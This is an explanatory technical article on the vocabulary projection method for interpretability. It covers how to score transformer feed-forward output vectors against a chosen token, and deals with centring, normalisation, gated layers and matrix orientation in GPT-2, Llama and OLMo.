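# Finding the feed-forward vectors that promote a token: the Geva et al. vocabulary projection method

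## How a feed-forward layer contributes to the next word

Vocabulary projection is a method for reading the weights of a language model as lists of words. The feed-forward layers of a typical language model hold tens or hundreds of thousands of fixed vectors, which the model adds, in varying amounts, to the running computation from which it predicts the next word. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the vector promotes the words with the highest scores. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used the method to find vectors that stand for recognisable concepts, such as breakfast or pronouns. Other researchers have started from a chosen word and used the method to search a model for the vectors that promote it.

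### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A leading space counts as part of the token, so " an" and "an" are separate tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Most large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture. A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token of the text. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position:

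stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, processes each position separately.

Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. A vector added in layer 5 therefore remains a term in the final sum, though a later layer can cancel it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this.

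After the last layer the model turns the stream into a prediction. It first normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix contains one vector per token, the token direction, with the same length as the stream. The dot product of the stream with a token direction (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step in one line, where *h* is the final stream, LN the normalisation and *W* the unembedding matrix:

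probabilities = softmax(*W* · LN(*h*))

### The layer as a sum over neurons

A plain feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function *f* between them. It has a set of hidden units, the neurons, and each neuron owns one vector in each matrix. Its input vector *k* determines how strongly it responds to the current stream *x*. Its output vector *v* is what it adds to the stream. The response is a single number, the activation *a*, and the layer's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

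FFN(*x*) = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *a*ᵢ = *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ)

Geva and colleagues call the input vector a key, the output vector a value vector and the activation a dynamic coefficient. Some models also add a bias vector, which is the same for every input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that Llama and several other recent families leave it out. Many newer models compute the activation using a second input vector that acts as a gate, but they still sum over the output vectors in the same way.

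For example, suppose the stream has only two entries, currently (1, 2), and the layer has three neurons. Suppose also that *f* is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Neuron | Input vector | Dot product with (1, 2) | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (3, −4) | (0, 0) |
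| 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The contributions add up to (2, −1), which moves the stream from (1, 2) to (3, 1). Neuron 2 has by far the longest output vector but contributes nothing, because its activation on this input is zero.

Suppose the toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with the directions (1, 0) for " tea", (0, 1) for " rain" and (0.5, 0.5) for " the", and ignore the normalisation. Before the layer, the logits are 1 for " tea", 2 for " rain" and 1.5 for " the", which gives " rain" a probability of 51% and " tea" 19%. Neuron 1 raises the logit for " tea" and neuron 3 lowers the logit for " rain", so the logits after the layer are 3, 1 and 2. The probability of " tea" is now 67% and that of " rain" is 9%.

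The activations depend on the input text, but the output vectors are weights, which stay fixed after training. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore study these vectors without running it.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has one output vector with 768 entries, so the model has 36,864 output vectors. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, has 36 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 396,288 output vectors. In the classic design, a layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the layer stack. At most 768 vectors with 768 entries can all be at right angles to one another, so some of GPT-2's output vectors must overlap, as must some of its 50,257 token directions. Nearly every output vector has a non-zero score for nearly every token, even when the two are unrelated.

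### Where the idea came from

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, trace vocabulary projection to the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. A model normally applies the unembedding matrix only to the final state of the stream. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the stream at earlier layers, as though the model had stopped there. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions often made sense well before the last layer and gradually approached the final prediction. In an example from a Northeastern University course page, the intermediate predictions for the text "Miles Davis plays the" change from "thing" to "jazz", and the model's final prediction is "trumpet".

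The design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that the output matrix can interpret vectors from earlier layers. A network could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer, and the output matrix would then give meaningful results only at the end. The usual explanation for why this doesn't happen is that each layer only adds a correction to a shared stream, so there is little reason for the coordinate system to change between layers.

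The logit lens reads a state, which exists only while the model processes a particular text. To read the weights themselves, researchers had to view the feed-forward layer as a collection of separate items, an idea that came from research on neural memories. A key-value memory compares a query with a set of stored keys and returns a blend of the values attached to them, weighted by how well each key matches. The feed-forward layer uses nearly the same formula, except that its weights on the values don't have to sum to one. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the inventors of the transformer with pointing out the resemblance in 2017, and in 2019 Sukhbaatar and colleagues used it to fold the feed-forward parameters into the attention layers.

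In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text keeps in its memories. To study the input side, they sampled 160 neurons and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

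The team multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token was the one that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the agreement rose, to as much as 3.5%, where random guessing would have given 0.0004%. In the upper layers, then, what activates a neuron is linked to what it promotes far more strongly than chance would predict, though the exact token usually differed. The test was strict because it used only one passage per neuron and a vocabulary of about 268,000 words. Of the 100 vectors with the most sharply peaked token distributions, 97 came from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the vector's top token was the next word in at least one of the neuron's top 50 passages. The top token of one vector in layer 15 was "each", which was the next word in 68% of its neuron's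 top passages.

In the same experiments, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output was not the top token of any of its neurons. A single output vector is therefore better understood as one of hundreds of contributions to the layer's output than as a prediction in its own right.

Geva and colleagues also assumed that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final one, but they called this assumption naive and suspected that it might not hold in the lower layers. The 2022 paper nevertheless projected single output vectors from every layer of the Wikipedia model and GPT-2 onto the vocabulary. Its annotators found recognisable concepts at all depths, including the lower layers, where the earlier test had found almost no agreement. The two results are compatible because a vector whose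 top tokens are all drinks may express a concept without matching the exact word that follows a particular passage.

Researchers can study a feed-forward layer one neuron at a time or as a whole. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes both views. In the per-layer view, the whole pattern of activations acts as the key and the output matrix maps it to a value, so the meaning lies in combinations and a single output vector need not mean anything. There is some evidence, however, that neurons are reasonable units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a model's internal states into simpler parts. In models including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, the two scored in a similar range on a standard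 set of tests, with the autoencoders slightly ahead on some. These tests mostly concern when a neuron is active and what happens when someone alters it, so they provide less evidence about which tokens its output vector promotes.

### Two directions of reading

The static score is the dot product of an output vector with a token direction. It measures how much the vector raises or lowers that token's logit per unit of activation. The toy model's static scores all fit in a small table.

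| Token | Output vector 1 | Output vector 2 | Output vector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " tea" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| " rain" | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| " the" | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores can be arranged in a table with a column for each feed-forward vector and a row for each token. A vector's column is its vocabulary projection, and sorting it puts the tokens that the vector promotes at the top. In 2022, Geva and colleagues picked vectors at random and looked for a theme among the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. Sorting a token's row instead shows which vectors promote that token. For GPT-2 small, the full table would have about 1.85 billion entries, but a search for one token needs only one row of 36,864.

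A token can rank first in a vector's column even when that vector doesn't rank first in the token's row. In the toy table, " tea" is the top token of vector 1, but vector 2 has a higher score for " tea". A vector can also rank first in a token's row and promote other tokens about as strongly. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) investigated what makes GPT-2 Large choose " an" over " a". By swapping activations between two prompts, they traced much of the effect to one neuron in layer 31. They then scored every neuron in the model against " an", and this neuron scored well above the rest. When they searched for a neuron specific to " though", they found one in layer 28 that also promotes " however".

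In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) later used the name "next-token neurons" for neurons whose output vectors match a particular token. They scored each neuron by its highest score with any token and kept the top 40 in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. This procedure finds neurons that strongly match some token, but it may not find any for a word the researcher chooses in advance.

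A user can also search for vectors by keyword, without computing a row. *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) presented an interactive tool that stores the top tokens of every output vector and lets the user search these lists like text documents in a search engine. Searching for "software", "developer" and "engineer" returned two vectors with coherent lists, one in layer 10 and one in layer 17 of a 24-layer GPT-2. Benz and colleagues kept this search in their 2026 tool. It is convenient for finding a loose concept with several obvious keywords. But the index contains only the top tokens of each column, so the search misses a vector that gives the wanted word a high score but gives many other words higher ones. Sorting the row for that word would still rank the vector near the top.

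## The score: what the dot product measures

Sorting a token's row compares the static scores of different vectors, which makes sense only if a score means the same thing for every vector. Whether it does depends on the steps between the dot product and the final probabilities. Geva and colleagues' 2022 derivation of how the two are linked is a good starting point, but it leaves out some steps that matter for a search.

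### From the dot product to the probability

Take a residual stream *x*, a token with direction *u*, and a neuron that adds its output vector *v* with activation *a*. The token's logit was *u* · *x*. After the addition it is:

*u* · (*x* + *av*) = *u* · *x* + *a*(*u* · *v*)

The softmax then applies the exponential function, which turns the sum into a product:

exp(*u* · *x* + *a*(*u* · *v*)) = exp(*u* · *x*) × exp(*a*(*u* · *v*))

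The first factor is the token's unnormalised probability without the neuron, which is the number the softmax computes before dividing by the total. The neuron multiplies this number by the second factor. If *a*(*u* · *v*) is 1, the unnormalised probability grows by a factor of about 2.7. A value of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a value of −1 shrinks it by the same factor.

Geva and colleagues call *a*(*u* · *v*) the effective score. It is the static score *u* · *v* multiplied by the activation *a*, which is the same for every token. A positive activation therefore scales every score in a vector's column equally and doesn't change the order of the tokens. But each vector in a token's row has its own activation, so sorting the row by static score ranks the vectors by their effect per unit of activation, which can differ greatly from their effect on a real text.

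In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues studied about 1,600 cases in which a feed-forward layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place. In each case, they selected the layer's ten largest contributors, ranked by the size of the activation times the length of the output vector. The highest effective score among the ten for the winning token averaged 8.5, compared with 0.2 for ten random neurons from the same layer.

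A negative activation reverses the effect of a vector's static scores. If a vector scores 3 for " tea" and −4 for " rain", an activation of −0.1 lowers the logit for " tea" by 0.3 and raises the logit for " rain" by 0.4. The ReLU function never produces negative activations, but GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU, which dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs. Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative activations are sometimes among the ten largest contributors in a GPT-2 layer. A search that keeps only high positive scores will therefore miss vectors that promote the word when their activation is negative. GELU's minimum limits how much these vectors can raise the word's logit in GPT-2, but many gated layers have no such limit on negative activations.

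### Why a positive score can lower a probability

A positive effective score raises a token's logit and unnormalised probability, and a negative one lowers them, but the probability itself doesn't always change in the same direction. Geva and colleagues concluded that it does, treating the total by which the softmax divides as a constant. That total is the same for every token, but it changes when the neuron adds its vector, because the vector also changes other tokens' logits.

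Write *p* for a token's probability before the addition and *s* for its effective score. The new probability is:

new *p* = *p* × exp(*s*) / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of *p* × exp(*s*) over all tokens

*Z* is the average of exp(*s*) across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. A token's probability rises only if its exp(*s*) is greater than this average. In the following example, none of the three tokens has a negative score.

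| Token | Probability before | Effective score | exp(score) | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.824 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.443 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.109 |

The products add up to *Z* = 1.84. Token 1's probability would rise only if its score were above 0.61, the logarithm of 1.84. Its score is positive but only 0.5, so its probability falls from 50% to about 45%, and token 2 gains the difference.

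The token with the highest effective score always gains probability and the one with the lowest always loses it, unless all the tokens with any probability share the same score, because an average lies between its largest and smallest members. The correction therefore matters little when reading the top of a vector's column, but it matters more when searching a row. A vector with a score of 2 for " tea" and 3 for " coffee" will look like a good result in a search for " tea", but it can make " tea" less likely where the model already gives " coffee" a high probability.

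Comparing two tokens avoids the problem because their probabilities have the same divisor, which cancels in the ratio. The ratio changes by a factor of exp(*s*₁ − *s*₂), regardless of the other tokens' scores. In the example, the ratio of token 1 to token 2 was 5 to 3. The score difference of −0.5 multiplies this ratio by 0.61, making the two tokens almost equally likely.

### Centring the token directions

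Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a score of zero has no special meaning. Suppose someone adds the same vector *c* to every token direction in the unembedding matrix. Every logit changes by the same amount, the dot product of *c* with the final stream. Shifting all logits equally doesn't change the softmax output, so the model's predictions stay the same.

The static scores do change, however, because every score in the column of a vector *v* shifts by *c* · *v*. This preserves the order of tokens within the column, but the shift differs between columns, so the order of vectors within a row can change. A ranking of neurons by raw score therefore depends partly on an offset that has no effect on the model's output.

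In a small example, token 1 has the direction (1, 0) and token 2 has the direction (0, 1). A researcher wants to know which of two output vectors promotes token 1 more.

| | Vector A: (1, 0) | Vector B: (1.2, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score for token 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Raw score for token 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Centred score for token 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Vector B has the higher raw score, but it raises both tokens by nearly the same amount. If the two tokens start at 50% each and the activation is 1, vector A raises token 1 to 73%, and vector B raises it to only 52.5%. The centred scores rank the vectors correctly. To compute them, one subtracts the average token direction, here (0.5, 0.5), from each token direction before taking the dot product. Subtracting each column's average from the scores in that column gives the same result. A search for one word still needs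 only one row, because the average direction can be computed once, in advance.

According to the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page in the documentation for TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying transformers, centring the token directions changes the logits but not the log probabilities. It also makes researchers less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) centred the token directions before comparing neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Geva and colleagues didn't need to do this for their concept lists, because they sorted columns.

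The choice of reference point does matter for another of Geva and colleagues' conclusions. They asked whether feed-forward layers build a prediction mainly by raising the scores of candidate tokens or by lowering those of rivals. When a token rose to first place, the ten vectors that contributed most to the layer's output gave it an average effective score of 1.3. When a token dropped out of first place, the average was 0.1, and they inferred that the layer wasn't eliminating it directly. But 0.1 is neutral only if those vectors also gave the rest of the vocabulary about 0. If they gave the average token a score of 1, then a score of 0.1 would lower the token relative to the others. Gurnee and colleagues, who worked with centred directions, found many neurons near the end of GPT-2 Medium that lower the logits of a related set of tokens. They concluded that late layers both promote and suppress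 tokens.

Centring is also limited, because it uses the plain average over the vocabulary, in which a rare fragment counts as much as " the", whereas the softmax total weights tokens by their current probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so one of these neurons that favours common tokens will still have a high centred score for " the", although it does nothing specific to that word.

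Scoring the token against another specific token avoids this problem. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) study the difference between two logits, such as " she" minus " he". The corresponding direction is one token direction minus the other, so anything common to both cancels and no centring is needed. If we ignore the final normalisation, the score multiplied by the activation is exactly the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. However, the score depends on which token is used for comparison, and a vector that promotes " she" over " he" may still promote " her" more than either.

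### The final normalisation

So far the derivation has multiplied the stream directly by the token directions. Real models normalise the stream first. In GPT-2 and many other models the operation is LayerNorm, which works on the final stream *h* as follows:

LN(*h*) = *g* ⊙ (*h* − *μ*) / *σ* + *b*

Here *μ* is the mean of the stream's entries and *σ* is their standard deviation. The gain *g* and the bias *b* are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Llama and many other newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean.

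Multiplying the stream by the gain *g* and then taking the dot product with a token direction *u* gives the same number as taking the dot product with *g* ⊙ *u*. One can therefore build the gain into the token directions once, which researchers call folding. Skipping this step can change the order of the tokens. Suppose the gain is (0.5, 2), the output vector is (1, 0.5), and the tokens " tea" and " rain" have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The raw scores are 1 for " tea" and 0.5 for " rain". With the gain folded in, they are 0.5 for " tea" and 1 for " rain".

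The bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit regardless of the neurons' activations, so it doesn't affect a neuron's score. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so it completely removes an output vector whose entries are all equal, such as (5, 5, 5, 5). For models with LayerNorm, one should therefore subtract from each output vector the mean of its own entries. This is different from centring the token directions, which averages across tokens rather than across the entries of one vector, and TransformerLens has a separate setting for each. Centring the output vectors doesn't apply to models with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

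Put together, a neuron's contribution to a token's logit, relative to the average token, is:

contribution = (*a* / *σ*) × *v* · (*g* ⊙ (*u* − average *u*))

Everything to the right of the multiplication sign comes from the weights, and this is the score to use in a search. Older versions of the TransformerLens library did the folding and centring automatically when they loaded a model. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the recommended loading method since version 3 keeps the raw weights, and users have to switch the processing on. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong results for this kind of analysis. Code from an older tutorial, once updated to the new loading method, may therefore run without an error but produce a different ranking.

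#### The scale depends on the input

The remaining part of the normalisation, the division by *σ*, can't be folded into the weights because it depends on the whole final stream, and so on everything that every layer has added for the text in question. A contribution that raises a logit by 2 when *σ* is 1 raises it by only 1 when *σ* is 2. At any one position, *σ* is the same for all neurons and all tokens, so it doesn't affect their order. But even when the activation is known, multiplying it by the static score doesn't give the change in a logit until the result is divided by *σ*. The average of 8.5 from the GPT-2 experiment, for example, would multiply an unnormalised probability by almost 5,000 if it were exponentiated directly, but the model divides by *σ* first.

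The neuron's own vector is part of the stream, so it also helps determine *σ*. Most analyses ignore this and treat the scale as fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. It computes each head's effect on the correct token's logit twice, once with the scale held fixed and once by removing the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The two results differ by 49% of the average effect.

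That figure probably overstates the problem for a typical neuron. An attention head writes a much larger vector than most single neurons do, and some of the error may be a shift common to all logits, which the softmax would cancel. Stolfo and colleagues ran a more relevant test on 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They set each neuron's activation to its average value and recorded how much the model's prediction error changed, with the scale either free to change or held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for these neurons.

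It mattered a great deal for six others, known as entropy neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. When they raised its activation, *σ* grew sharply. A larger *σ* brings all the logits closer together, so the model becomes less confident while the order of its predictions stays much the same. For example, if the top two logits are 2 apart and all other tokens have negligible probability, the leading token has a probability of 88%. Doubling *σ* halves the gap and reduces that probability to 73%.

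Stolfo and colleagues explained how a long vector can have so little direct effect. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 independent directions in the stream have almost no influence on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these. The change of scale accounts for around 80% of such neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and for 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models they tested. A static score leaves out this part of the effect. This mostly doesn't matter when looking for vectors that promote a particular word, since an entropy neuron acts on the whole vocabulary. But a score near zero does not prove that a neuron has no influence on the word's probability.

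Dunefsky and Cohan looked at whether the normalisation also changes the direction that a token reads from the stream. For a small change to the stream, LayerNorm discards the part that shifts all entries equally and the part that points along the stream itself, and it rescales the rest. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, these two parts make up very little of a typical direction. They computed directions for several tasks with and without LayerNorm, and the cosine similarity between the two versions never fell below 0.998, where 1 means identical. They also proved that for a random direction in a stream of GPT-2 Small's size, the expected angle between the versions is below about 4 degrees. But token directions aren't random, and the direction of a token that the model is about to predict tends to point along the stream, so ignoring LayerNorm is likely to be less accurate for that token.

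#### The overlap test on GPT-2

Geva and colleagues left normalisation out of their derivation and checked separately whether it would have changed their lists. For every output vector in GPT-2, they compared the 30 highest-scoring tokens with the 30 they got after passing the vector through LayerNorm by itself. The overlap, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists, averaged 64.5%, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. The lists for real vectors and those for random vectors had an overlap of about 0%.

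The random comparison is easy to beat, because two random sets of 30 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would share only 0.02 tokens on average. Still, with more than 20 tokens in common, a list about drinks will usually still be about drinks. The test therefore supports Geva and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts survive.

The test is weaker evidence about the normalisation that the model performs. Dividing a vector by its own standard deviation can't reorder its tokens, so the differences between the lists must come from the other parts of LayerNorm. The model also normalises the whole stream rather than each neuron's vector, and it adds the bias once rather than once per neuron. The test therefore doesn't examine the input-dependent scale. It also compares only columns, and a change that leaves most of a vector's top 30 tokens in place could still move the vector far up or down a token's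 row. A search doesn't need to rely on the overlap, because folding in the gain takes only one multiplication per entry.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only how closely they point in the same direction. In a token's row, the token direction is fixed, so the two measures differ only because the dot product also depends on the length of each output vector. In a vector's column, the output vector is fixed, and the difference comes from the lengths of the token directions.

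The dot product is useful because it accounts for a vector's length, which affects the logits. Suppose two output vectors point exactly along the direction for " an", but one is ten times as long. They have the same cosine similarity with that direction, but at the same activation the longer one raises the logit ten times as much. The ranking of GPT-2 Large's neurons against " an", in which the " an" neuron came first, used the dot product for this reason.

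The objection to the dot product is that it depends on the output vector's length, which is partly arbitrary. In a layer with ReLU, one can double a neuron's input vector and input bias and halve its output vector. The activation doubles, so the layer's output stays the same. But the neuron's static score for every token halves, while its cosine similarities don't change. With GELU, this rescaling preserves the output only approximately, but the length is still partly arbitrary.

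Training limits this freedom somewhat, because most language models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. For a given product of the two lengths, the penalty is smallest when the input and output vectors are equally long, so weight decay discourages extreme imbalances. It also suggests that a neuron with large weights is doing something useful, so Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Apart from the entropy neuron, most were relatively uninteresting and mainly responded to the marker at the start of a text.

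A neuron's typical activation can't be determined from the length of its vector. Suppose one neuron has a static score of 1.5 for a word and usually reaches an activation of 0.2 when it responds, while another has a score of 0.5 and usually reaches 4. The first adds 0.3 before the final scaling and the second adds 2, although the dot product ranks the first higher. Cosine similarity doesn't solve this either, since it ignores both length and activation.

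The direct remedy is to run the model on a sample of text and multiply each static score by the neuron's typical activation. For a neuron that responds rarely but strongly, an average over the positions where it is active, or a high percentile, gives a better idea of what it can do than an average over all positions. Without running the model, one can multiply the static score by the length of the neuron's input vector, after folding in the gain of the normalisation that precedes the layer. That normalisation gives the stream a roughly constant length, so a longer input vector tends to produce larger activations. In a ReLU layer, this product also stays the same when one vector is doubled and the other halved, so it doesn't depend on how the scale is split between them. It doesn't measure how often the stream lines up with the input vector, which requires running the model.

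## Which weights to read: up-projection, down-projection and gate

The dot product of a neuron's output vector with a token direction shows how strongly the neuron promotes that token. The output vectors are in the second matrix of the feed-forward layer, which Geva and colleagues call *W*_V and most current code calls the down-projection. Some accounts of the method refer instead to columns of the up-projection, but that matrix contains the input vectors. The mistake is hard to notice because input and output vectors have the same number of dimensions, so a search of the wrong matrix runs without an error and returns a plausible ranking.

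"Up" and "down" refer to the number of entries in a vector, not to raising or lowering a token's score. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model Meta released in 2024, the stream has 4,096 entries and each layer has 14,336 neurons. The up-projection turns a vector of 4,096 entries into one of 14,336, one per neuron, and the down-projection turns a vector of 14,336 entries back into one of 4,096.

### Names and shapes

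Whether a neuron's vector is a row or a column depends on the notation. The 2022 paper gives *W*_V one row per neuron, which makes it a 3,072 × 768 matrix in GPT-2 small, but inconsistently calls the value vectors its columns. They must be the rows, because a column has 3,072 entries and the residual stream has only 768. Many newer papers, including *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), transpose the matrix, so their value vectors are columns.

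Whether a neuron's output vector is a row or a column of the down-projection matrix depends on the software. PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with one row per output and one column per input. Llama's down-projection has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so each neuron's output vector is a column. For GPT-2, however, Hugging Face's Transformers library keeps OpenAI's original layer type. Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities* describes it as a linear layer with transposed weights, so the output vectors are rows. TransformerLens uses one orientation for all models and lists the shapes on its *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* page.

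In the table, *d* is the length of the stream and *n* is the number of neurons in a layer.

| Notation or library | Input side | Input vector is a | Output side | Output vector is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | *W*_K, *n* × *d* | row | *W*_V, *n* × *d* | row |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | *W*_in and *W*_gate, *n* × *d* | row | *W*_out, *d* × *n* | column |
| TransformerLens | `W_in` and `W_gate`, *d* × *n* | column | `W_out`, *n* × *d* | row |
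| Llama in Transformers | `up_proj` and `gate_proj`, *n* × *d* | row | `down_proj`, *d* × *n* | column |
| GPT-2 in Transformers | `c_fc`, *d* × *n* | column | `c_proj`, *n* × *d* | row |

The name *W*_out therefore refers to matrices with opposite orientations in different places. GPT-2's name `c_proj` is also ambiguous because, as Modular's *Weight adaptation* notes, the attention layers have a matrix with that name too. The matrix to search is `mlp.c_proj`.

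If `u` is the token direction, with the gain folded in and the average direction subtracted, then `u @ down_proj.weight` gives the static scores of all 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer. GPT-2 reverses the order, so the equivalent is `mlp.c_proj.weight @ u`. Multiplying along the wrong axis of either matrix causes an error because the lengths don't match.

### Gated layers

GPT-2 has one input vector per neuron, but Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models have two. Raschka describes this gated design as part of the recipe that most strong current models share. Each neuron has a gate vector and an up vector, which both read the normalised stream *x*, and a down vector, which is its output vector. The neuron's activation is:

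*a* = Swish(*x* · gate vector) × (*x* · up vector)

Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is close to *z* for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between. Gemma models use GELU instead.

The up vector's dot product can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Suppose a neuron's down vector has a static score of 0.5 for " tea" and −1 for " rain". The table shows the neuron's contribution to each logit, before the final normalisation, in four situations.

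| Gate dot product | Up dot product | Activation | Effect on " tea" | Effect on " rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | +2.9 | −5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −2.9 | +5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The most the neuron adds to any word is 5.7, for " rain", even though " rain" has a negative static score. Both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens in a vocabulary projection therefore matter in a gated model.

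The sign of the static score is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both the up vector and the down vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the activation also changes sign and cancels the change in the down vector. But every static score in the neuron's column changes sign, so a neuron that ranked first in a token's row would rank last.

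One of their examples is a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector, projected onto the vocabulary, gives "when" the lowest score. In a sample of 20 million tokens, the neuron's activation ranged from −6.1 to 2.7. A negative activation reverses the vector's sign, so the neuron's largest effects promote "when".

Another neuron, in OLMo-7B's last layer, appears in two publications with opposite signs. The token "again" is at the bottom of the neuron's output projection in the 2025 paper, but at the top in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026). The up vector's sign is also flipped, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

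A search of a gated model should therefore rank neurons by the absolute value of the centred score and record its sign. Finding the activation's usual sign requires running the model, because the weights alone can mislead. If the gate and up vectors point in similar directions, their dot products with the stream should usually have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. The "again" neuron is an exception. With the signs as in GLUScope, its gate and up vectors are similar, yet in 67.7% of cases the gate's dot product was positive and the up vector's was negative, so the neuron lowered the logit for "again". In another 17.3% of cases both were negative, and the neuron raised the logit. The strongest of these cases often came where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once".

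### A search that used the up-projection

At least one study has deliberately searched the up-projection. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, multiplied the up vectors of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by the unembedding matrix, which took less than eight seconds on a single graphics card.

Davies didn't rank the neurons by raw dot product. He applied the softmax to each neuron's scores, as if the up vector were a final stream, and divided the target token's probability by the average probability of the neuron's 100 highest-ranking tokens. The softmax total cancels, which leaves:

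selection score = exp(*s*) / average of exp(score) over the neuron's top 100 tokens

Here *s* is the dot product of the up vector with the target token's direction. Davies also describes the divisor as the sum over the 100 tokens, which makes every value 100 times smaller but doesn't affect the ranking. A neuron that gives " dog" and 99 other words the same high score gets a value of 1, however high that score is. A neuron that gives " dog" a far higher score than any other token gets close to 100. Neurons specific to the target therefore rank highest, whereas with a plain dot product, neurons that promote the target along with many other words can also rank highly. Any offset that a neuron adds to the scores of all tokens cancels, so the token directions don't need to be centred.

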